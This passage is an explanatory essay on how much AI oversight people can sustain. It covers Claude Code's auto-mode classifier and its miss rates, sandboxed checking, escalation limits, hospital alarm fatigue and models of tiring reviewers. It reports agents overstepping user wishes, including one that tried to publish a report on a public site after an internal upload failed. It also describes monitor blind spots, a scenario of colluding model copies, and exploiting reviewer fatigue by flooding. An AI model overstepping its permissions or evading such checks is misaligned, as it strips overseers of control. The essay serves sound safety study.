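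Perez finds that neither AI laws nor the American continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking require an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum during an AI interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments. Each sector would have its own minimum. For the message service, the minimum might be to answer urgent messages and let billing questions wait. Staff would have to open every message to find the urgent ones, unless patients marked them or a simpler program sorted them.

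## The view that fewer decisions should reach people

If a simpler program could sort the patient messages during a halt, the service would need far fewer than a hundred people to stand in for its AI. Some AI developers and legal researchers want more arrangements like this. So does Waymo, which changed its robotaxis' software after a mass stoppage so that the cars would need less human help. On this view, human attention is too scarce to be the default fallback, so machines should handle most stops and pass to people only the cases software can't settle.

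Part of the argument is about speed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that its user lacks the information to intervene in time. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite Wiener and argue that AI agents already act too fast and too often for the people legally responsible for them to keep up. Hiring more reviewers is a slow way to catch up. If the message service grew tenfold and still escalated 1% of its messages, it would need ten reviewers instead of one.

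People also stop paying attention when a system keeps asking for their approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks before most file edits and commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. These figures suggest approval fatigue, a slower or weaker response in people who must approve an AI's actions again and again. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless, and some of the rejected plans were presumably safe but not what the user wanted. Still, a less careful check that users leave on may prevent more harm than a more careful one that they switch off.

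### An automated checker in place of routine approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic explained the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and has since made auto mode the usual starting mode.

Some actions skip the classifier because they can do little lasting damage. The agent may search and read files, and may edit files inside the project, where users can review and undo the changes. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier before it runs, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to websites.

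The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information to filter out false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but let through a larger number of dangerous actions.

| Anthropic's tests, March 2026 | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
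| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones that exceeded the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

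When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. It usually finds one or asks the user for permission. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false blocks occurred at random at the 0.4% rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks, so false alarms alone should rarely trigger manual approval.

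This last step still relies on a person at a difficult moment, when the agent has been pushing repeatedly against a limit and the user may not have looked at the session for hours. If Claude Code has no way to ask anyone, it ends the process. Ending it is fine for a coding task that can wait until morning, but not for the message service.

The checker can fail too. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code denies an action when the server reviewing it returns no verdict. Anthropic can also turn off auto mode remotely, and new sessions then start in manual mode. A fault in the checker could therefore send many users back to manual approval at the same time, after weeks of approving very little.

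### What the checker may miss

Anthropic's own tests favour the checker. In one study, it blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users presumably chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

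Another advantage of a checker over people is that its developer can correct it for everyone at once. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

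The 17% miss rate in the March tests is more worrying because Claude had really tried to take those actions. The rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic has also since replaced the model it tested. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

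The checker may also share the main model's blind spots. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 1% get past both when the failures are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same actions. Blycha and colleagues cite research showing that language models recognise their own outputs and rate them more favourably than those of other models, and they suggest using a different model for oversight. Claude Code's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5. If that is unavailable, the replacement is usually the same model doing the work. The default also comes from the same developer as the main model, so similar training could have left both with the same weaknesses. The classifier's higher miss rate on Claude's real actions than on artificial leaks is consistent with this, although the reason may be that consent is harder to judge.

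Changing the model wouldn't fix a checker that lacks the necessary information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A checker that reads only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

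Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and tested six existing safety systems on them. Between 35.3% and 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results are better evidence about the general design than about the checker Anthropic supplies.

Their alternative, Caper, copies the agent's workspace and runs the command in isolation. It then gives a separate model a short report of what the command did. Caper keeps the changes if that model approves; otherwise, it restores the earlier copy and tells the agent why. Harm fell to 7.8% of the tasks, and Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the hidden code was harmless. An automated checker with better evidence can apparently prevent more harm without interrupting people more often.

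This works only for effects that the software can observe and undo. Caper cuts off outside network access because it can't recall data that has already left the computer. The message service has a similar problem. If it sends a report of chest pain to a billing clerk, the harm to the patient happens later, and a trial run wouldn't reveal it.

### Falling back to an older model

Checking individual actions is little help when operators no longer trust the AI system as a whole. In that case, they could switch to a degraded mode, running a simpler or more restricted automated system instead of handing everything to people.

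A tentative proposal from early 2024 would have regulators require AI providers to build and test fallbacks of this kind. It came a few weeks after ChatGPT started producing nonsense on 20 February. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced that failure to a bug in how the model selected words.

The proposal's main example imagines GPT-5, then unreleased, watching for cyberattacks on a company's network. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch an attack themselves. It notifies its customers, sends their requests to the older GPT-4, and rewords them to suit that model. The company also has human security experts on call for extra monitoring. GPT-5 returns once OpenAI has stopped the threat, analysed it and fixed the problem. OpenAI would have planned and tested all of this in advance.

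If an older model could safely sort 90% of the patient messages and held the other 10% for people, ten people could cover a pause that would otherwise need 100. A four-hour drill would take 40 hours of labour instead of 400. The 90% is a guess, however, and the service would have to measure how many urgent messages the older model mislabelled instead of holding for people.

An older model won't help if it has the same fault. A trick that gets around the newer model's safeguards may also work on the older one, and corrupted patient records would mislead both. The proposal doesn't specify how far back a provider should go. If several years of models were under suspicion, the last trusted one might be much worse at the job.

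Somebody also has to keep the older model usable. The message service would need to retest it whenever the patient records system or the routing rules changed. The provider would have to keep enough computing capacity free for a sudden switch, possibly by many customers at once. Other safeguards may not work with an older model. For instance, Claude Code's auto mode doesn't support Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, so a programmer who fell back to either would lose the automated checker and have to approve actions by hand again.

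### Limiting the number of escalations

Blycha and colleagues propose controlling how many decisions reach people. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, the person legally responsible for an AI agent writes rules for it in advance. Software checks each action against those rules before it happens and can allow it, deny it, forward it to a central system or escalate it to the responsible person. Only escalation takes up that person's time. Blycha and colleagues compare this approach to setting in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares.

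The rules also set a rate of escalation. If there is a flood of escalations, the rules either narrow what the AI may do or require a second approver. The AI agent can't create or suppress escalations, and once a person approves an action, the software carries out exactly that action.

Suppose the message service set its limit at 20 escalations an hour, and an outbreak of an unfamiliar illness raised the hourly number from ten to 100. At six minutes each, 100 escalations would occupy ten people. Requiring a second approver would raise that to 20 people, which may make the decisions more careful but would use more attention when it is scarcest.

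The service could instead restrict the AI to billing questions and repeat prescriptions. That would end the flood of escalations, but staff would still have to deal with the other messages. If those made up 30% of the inbox, staff would receive 300 an hour, enough work for 30 people. When work can't wait, narrowing what the AI may do amounts to a partial halt, which also needs a human fallback. Restricting a research or coding agent saves more of people's attention, because many of the forbidden actions can wait.

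Narrow permissions can block useful work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares models that try to grant an agent only the permissions its task requires. One model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did so in 11%. In those cases, the agent either fails the task or asks the user for the missing permission, so some decisions still reach people.

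AULA would also learn from the responsible person's past decisions. The learning component could restrict the AI further or escalate more often, but it could never give the AI new powers by itself. If the person consistently approved one type of action, the component could propose a new rule, and approving that rule once would replace all later approvals. This would save considerable time if the earlier approvals were careful. If the person had been approving almost everything without reading it, the proposed rule would be based on that habit, and the record of decisions might look much the same in either case.

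Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't control how well people evaluate what reaches them. It records each approval under a named person, which makes a careless approval traceable but doesn't prevent it. They are running simulations to compare AULA with existing controls and haven't yet published the results.

### Less practice for the people who remain

If automation cut the message service's escalations from ten an hour to one, a reviewer would see eight in a shift instead of 80. Those eight would probably be harder, since software would have settled the easy cases. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, and Gan and Gan's model suggests that an organisation may let it develop even when it foresees the consequences.

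These numbers may overstate the loss of practice, because approving routine requests without reading them does little to maintain skill. Removing nine escalations an hour would also free 54 minutes of the reviewer's time. The service could use some of that time for practice without the AI. It could instead save the money by giving the reviewer other duties, but then the skill would probably fade.

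Anthropic sells the product whose checker it recommends, and it benefits when customers let its agents work longer without interruption. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more packages of code changes. Yet it advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Claude Code also still starts in manual mode by default for organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. A programmer who follows the advice and leaves everything else to auto mode will check the riskiest changes by hand, with little recent practice on safer ones.

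## Whether more alarms make hospital staff respond worse

The case for sending people fewer decisions rests on the assumption that they respond worse when a system interrupts them often and usually without need. Hospital researchers have studied this with bedside monitors and reminders on clinicians' computers. Most monitor alarms need no action, which is hard to avoid when the danger is rare.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

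Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. A detector catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are true. In general,

share of alerts that are true = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, *s* is the share of those patients that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of the others that it wrongly flags.

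Catching all ten patients would raise the share of true alerts to only 17%. To make half of the alerts true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. If the condition were more common, affecting 100 of the 1,000 patients, two thirds of the same detector's alerts would be true.

Real screening can produce a larger share of false alarms than the example, even when the danger is more common. In the earlier study of Medicaid patients' messages, the first screen raised 729 flags per 1,000 messages and caught about 70 hazards, so fewer than one flag in ten was correct.

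If false alarms make people respond worse, a detector that catches less may protect more patients. A stricter detector might catch only 8 of the 10 patients but wrongly flag just 1% of the rest. If staff acted promptly on 90% of its alerts but only 60% of the original detector's, an average of 7.2 of the 10 patients would get a prompt response with the stricter detector, compared with 5.4 with the original. These response rates are invented, and the choice of detector depends on how far apart the real ones are.

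### Alarm counts in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

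Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the audible alarms for heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

A true alarm may not require intervention either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device kept correcting the problem, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment. Researchers call an alarm nonactionable if it requires no intervention, either because it is false or because the event does not matter.

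Drew and colleagues describe a death that brought attention to the problem, though they did not measure how staff responded to alarms. In 2010 a patient at a prominent American medical centre had a cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. A federal agency concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Alarm fatigue means a slower or weaker response to alarms, whatever the cause, after exposure to many that needed no action.

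### Tiredness, distrust and triage

Staff may respond worse because hours of interruptions tire them and wear down their attention. This could slow their response to every alarm, including those they trust. Rest should restore their attention, so hospitals could help with breaks, shorter shifts or periods of quieter work.

Learned distrust would not go away with rest. If one patient's monitor has given forty false alarms this morning, even a rested nurse has good reason to doubt the next one. This distrust would probably slow responses only to that monitor or that type of alarm, and the remedy is to make the alarm more accurate.

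Slow responses may also be due to triage. A busy nurse who notices and trusts an alarm may judge that it can wait until another patient's drugs are prepared. This could lengthen average response times without harming anyone. More staff would shorten the wait, as would information that lets a nurse judge urgency from a distance.

Distrust and triage overlap, since a sensible nurse considers how reliable a monitor has been when deciding what can wait. They differ most when the nurse has nothing else to do, because a nurse who was only setting priorities will then check the patient, while one who distrusts the monitor may not.

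### Response times after many nonactionable alarms

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in patients' rooms at a children's hospital for 210 hours. When a child's monitor sounded a potentially critical alarm with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted the nonactionable alarms that the monitor had produced in the two hours before.

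| Unit, and nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| General ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
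| General ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| General ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response time for the noisiest monitors was three times as long as for the quietest in intensive care, and twice as long on the ward. The differences between the middle and noisiest groups of monitors could be due to chance. Ward nurses answered half of the alarms from the noisiest monitors within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than for the quietest, but left a quarter for almost an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses deciding to leave certain alarms alone than like general tiredness, although it is based on only 58 alarms.

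The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. A nurse might have been slow because another patient needed help. They also counted only alarms from the same child, but tiredness should depend on every alarm a nurse has heard. The result therefore fits distrust of one child's monitor at least as well as it fits tiredness.

Bonafide later led a larger study on a children's medical unit. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the study covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

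Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 3.5 minutes when caring for one patient and 10.6 minutes when caring for more. Both results suggest that nurses were triaging, since nurses who had stopped noticing alarms could hardly have responded to the most dangerous ones so quickly.

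Nurses also responded in 5.5 minutes, rather than 10.7, when the same patient's earlier alarms had required intervention. Bonafide and colleagues had suspected this in 2015. Nurses may have learned to trust those monitors, or they may have been watching sicker children more closely. Tiredness may still contribute, since Healio lists time spent working and physical and mental fatigue among the factors that affect responses.

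### Which alarms nurses answer

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied how nurses choose which alarms to respond to. They monitored the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours and captured 5,451 critical alarms on camera. When the nurse was outside the room, a nurse came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms.

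Compared with alarms for low blood oxygen, the odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. The odds rose by 15% for each additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses were also more likely to come promptly for infants with acute problems, such as a bloodstream infection, than for those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms seldom need action.

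The low response rate of 26% may partly reflect how briefly the alarms sounded. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that went off while the nurse was elsewhere lasted no more than 10 seconds, so many had probably stopped before anyone could reach the room. In a questionnaire, the unit's nurses said they first look at a handheld device and consider what they know about the infant. Only 23% said they go straight to the room. The nurses did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle.

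These results support the explanation that staff triage alarms, and perhaps somewhat distrust ventilator alarms. They don't rule out alarm fatigue, because Joshi and colleagues did not test whether a run of nonactionable alarms slowed the response to the next one.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) compared staff responses in busier and quieter hours, using 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took about 0.8 seconds longer to confirm the most severe alarms and 21 seconds longer to confirm the less severe ones. The two larger departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour, so on this estimate doubling the number would add only about a second to the response to the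 most severe alarms.

When staff are busy, they seem to respond to the most urgent alarms first and let the others wait, as one would expect from triage. But more staff were on duty in the hours with more alarms, which may have hidden some fatigue. Staff have to press a button at the bedside to confirm a severe alarm, which shows that someone was there but doesn't prove that they examined the patient.

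### Reminders on clinicians' computers

A computer reminder is closer to an AI's escalation than a monitor alarm is, because it proposes something for a person to accept or reject. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City over three and a half years.

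Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

If each extra reminder directly caused the 30% drop in acceptance, adding reminders would soon reduce the number clinicians act on. A clinician who received three reminders per visit and accepted 20% of them would act on an average of 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14% and the average to 0.56. With a fifth, the average would fall to 0.49. But the 30% comes from comparing different clinicians' averages, not the same clinician's heavier and lighter visits, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the drop.

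Two results are evidence against tiredness as the explanation. Clinicians with more patients or visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline if repetition dulled people's response. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, visits per year is a crude measure of workload and wouldn't reveal fatigue at the end of a long shift.

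The effect of repeated reminders fits learned distrust better. Clinicians rejected 88% of later repeats of a reminder for the same patient if they had rejected it at first, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may match how often they respond to how often responding is useful. Someone who acted on a random 15% of alerts from the detector in the earlier example would help only one or two of the nine patients it had correctly flagged.

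A clinician may be right to reject a reminder, for example when a patient who refused a vaccine in March refuses it again in May. Ancker and colleagues did not check whether individual rejections were appropriate, so the lower acceptance they found doesn't necessarily mean that decisions got worse.

Other studies of computer alerts conflict. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They found no such decline in their own study, and they also cite a review that found no relation between the number of drug-safety alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

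### What staff report about themselves

Many recent studies rely on staff's own reports of how alarms affect them. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues surveyed 70 nurses at a university hospital in Munich. The 59 who completed the main questionnaire scored an average of 17.7 out of 36, which the researchers call moderate to high alarm fatigue. Scores did not differ significantly with experience or working days. But the comparison by experience included only six nurses with a year or less in intensive care, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

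A score like this is weaker evidence than a response time because it doesn't measure what a nurse does when an alarm sounds. Nurses may find alarms exhausting but still answer them promptly, or may report no problem because they no longer notice them. Four of the nine questions concern conditions on the ward, such as whether staff receive updated instructions about alarms. Answers to those four were not very consistent with one another; their reliability was 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.70. The scores correlated with the nurses' overall ratings of their own fatigue, but both are self-reports.

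Interviews can suggest how nurses respond to alarms. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. Some described colleagues who had become numb to alarms or had turned off blood-pressure monitoring to stop the noise. Others described finishing a task before dealing with a less urgent alarm. New nurses sometimes stopped whatever they were doing for any alarm, and learned to set priorities with experience. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 nurses and managers for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, and most said that the speed of a response depends on the alarm's possible consequences.

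One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) felt no fatigue from a hospital's computer alerts because staff didn't rely on them. This distrust might look like a good result on a questionnaire about fatigue.

Studies of newer devices have found similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. In some of the studies, staff ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them. But these counts don't show how much slower staff became or why.

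### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

If nonactionable alarms slow staff down, removing them should lead to faster responses. Hospitals can remove many by changing the threshold that triggers an alarm, or by adding a delay so that brief changes pass before it sounds. Delays could have a large effect because many alarms are short. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less.

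*Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* used stored data to compare an alarm that sounds when blood oxygen stays below 90% for 15 seconds with one set to 88% and 25 seconds. The looser setting gave 62% fewer alarms. At any setting, a tenth of the patients produced more than half of the alarms, so adjusting a few patients' monitors might achieve much of the reduction.

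A hospital can always get fewer alarms by loosening the limits, so a lower count isn't an improvement in itself. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) estimated that lowering the threshold to 35 beats a minute and adding a ten-second delay could remove up to 97% of slow-heartbeat alarms. However, anaesthetists in a survey it cites considered a threshold of 48 reasonable on average. Stored data also can't show whether staff would have responded faster to the remaining alarms.

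Studies on working wards have had mixed results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American study that adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate alarm limits by 15%. According to the review, nonactionable alarms fell by 43% without any compromise to patient safety. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that switched off several kinds of alarm, delayed its oxygen alarms by ten seconds and gave nurses standard training. These changes were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

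Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed responses to alarms in an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after training its 60 nurses. The training covered preparing patients' skin for sensors and adjusting alarm thresholds and delays. False alarms fell by 54%, and the share of all alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

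The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, so the percentage rose only because there were fewer alarms. True alarms, including a few technical ones, rose from 142 to 267. At least 22 true alarms must have gone without an effective response after the training, whereas before it there may have been none. The study had no control group, and the patients may have been sicker in the second period. Yousefinya and colleagues did not report whether patients fared better.

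Percentages can mislead in the same way with computer alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital whose pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose the hospital had removed 500 of every 1,000 alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden those 500. The override rate would have dropped from 93% (930 of 1,000) to 86% (430 of 500) without any change in how the pharmacists behaved.

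### What would settle the question

The findings on response times are more consistent with distrust and triage than with tiredness, but the studies mostly observed alarms as they occurred. For a more decisive test, researchers could randomly assign some wards to have fewer nonactionable alarms, with actionable alarms unchanged, then compare how quickly staff responded to actionable alarms and how patients fared.

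Hospitals can run trials of this kind. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* describes a trial in which 18 wards switched, in random order, to using fewer or no alarms that warn when a patient is getting up. The main outcome was the rate of falls, which reflects both any gain in staff attention and any harm from losing useful warnings. A trial of monitor alarms would therefore also need to measure how quickly staff respond to the remaining alarms.

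Such a trial would be expensive because actionable alarms are rare. Bonafide's larger study found one for every 11 hours of video. To distinguish a 60% rate of prompt responses from a 75% rate, a trial would need roughly 150 actionable alarms in each group, or about 3,300 hours of video in total. Joshi and colleagues cite a cost of more than $300 to record and analyse each hour, so the video would cost about $1 million. Their own method, a cheap camera that takes a picture every five seconds, should cost much less.

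The trial could also help separate the three explanations: fatigue, distrust and triage. A tired nurse with one noisy monitor and one quiet one should respond slowly to both, while a distrustful nurse should be slow only with the noisy one. A break should help the tired nurse but not the distrustful one. If an extra colleague on the shift removes most of the delay, triage was probably the main cause.

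An AI service could run a similar test more cheaply. The patient-message service could randomly vary the number of unnecessary escalations, add test cases with known answers, and record every response automatically. If its reviewers turned out to be distrustful rather than tired, longer breaks would help little, and the service would need a safeguard that was right more often.

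## How many AI actions a tiring reviewer can check

Researchers in "learning to defer" study when an AI system should ask a person for help. Most earlier systems assumed that the person's accuracy stays constant. Three papers from 2026 let it change with time or workload, and one finds that sending a reviewer every action can let through more danger than sending only some. These results depend on how quickly people tire, which the papers mostly assume. The largest study of AI approvals, with 1,053 testers, suggests that reviewers may miss most dangerous actions even at the start of a session.

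### When to hand over a case

Under the basic rule, the system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the condition as

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is the case, *y* is the correct answer and *m* is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the person gets this case right. The right side is the probability of the likeliest answer, which is the best the model can do. In practice, the system has to estimate both from past cases.

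If the patient-message AI is 92% sure that a message about a headache is routine, and a nurse judges such messages correctly 95% of the time, the AI should hand the message to the nurse. If it is 99% sure where to send a billing question, and the nurse would be right 97% of the time, it should route the question itself.

If the nurse tires, the left side becomes P*ₜ*(*mₜ* = *y* | *x*), where *t* is the time or the number of cases so far. Once the nurse's accuracy on headache messages drops to 88%, the AI should keep those too. Tracking the nurse's accuracy helps only if it crosses the model's during the day, because otherwise the AI would make the same choices without tracking it.

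The basic rule has two gaps that matter for safety. It gives every mistake the same weight, although missing a heart attack is far worse than checking a harmless message. It also treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for how asking a reviewer to check one case will affect their work on the next.

### A simulation in which more review lets through more danger

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person approving a coding agent's actions and made each review affect the later ones. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

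*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *n* is the number of reviews so far. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th review, 50% reliable at the 50th and only 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

Turan collected 125 actions, such as installing a software package or deploying a program to a test server, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

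With a perfect reviewer, the best policy was to escalate almost every action. The risk scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that any threshold that caught every dangerous action also flagged nearly every safe one. Turan also counted running an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary check. But with a tiring reviewer, escalating fewer actions let fewer dangerous ones through.

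| Reviews before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the best rates let many dangerous actions through. At 64%, the reviewer still receives 80 actions, far more than 25, and some dangerous actions run without review because the risk scores are poor.

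In this model, an unnecessary escalation does harm because it pushes every later action one place down the queue, where the reviewer is slightly less reliable. In a long queue, these small losses add up to the whole drop from the reviewer's current reliability, *r*, to the minimum of 0.2. Let *p* be the chance that the extra action is dangerous, and *q* the average chance for the actions after it. Escalating the extra action prevents more danger than it lets through only if *pr* > *q*(*r* − 0.2). For a fresh reviewer (*r* = 1), the action must be more than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the ones that follow.

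In the message service, one person handles ten escalations an hour, or 80 in a shift. If that person tired like Turan's reviewer with *C* = 25, and hazards were spread evenly over the shift, the person would catch about 65% of the hazards. Two such people handling 40 escalations each would catch 94%.

Turan stresses that this result comes from a model and is not direct evidence about real people. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in a particular way, and a different assumption could change the best escalation rate or remove the effect. All the results also come from the same 125 actions, and people could reasonably dispute the labels. When Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, it labeled 45 safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. If reviewers do tire this way, someone could exploit it by flooding them with harmless requests.

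### Planning around the reviewer's decline

Turan's guard uses one fixed threshold for the whole session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that plans ahead. It counts the cases it has already given the person and learns, by trial and error in simulated sessions, which further cases are worth the added workload. It also keeps the person's share of the work within set limits.

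FALCON's simulated person warms up before tiring. Accuracy rises along a short quadratic curve to a peak, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

*w* = *w*ₘᵢₙ + (*w*ₘₐₓ − *w*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *h*))),

where *w* is accuracy after *n* cases, *h* is the number of cases at which the person is halfway down, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. With one of their example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 80% and peaks at 95% after five cases. It is still above 94% after 50 cases, but falls to 72.5% after 100 and about 50% after 150. A few extra cases do little harm in the first hour of such a session and a good deal of harm near the middle.

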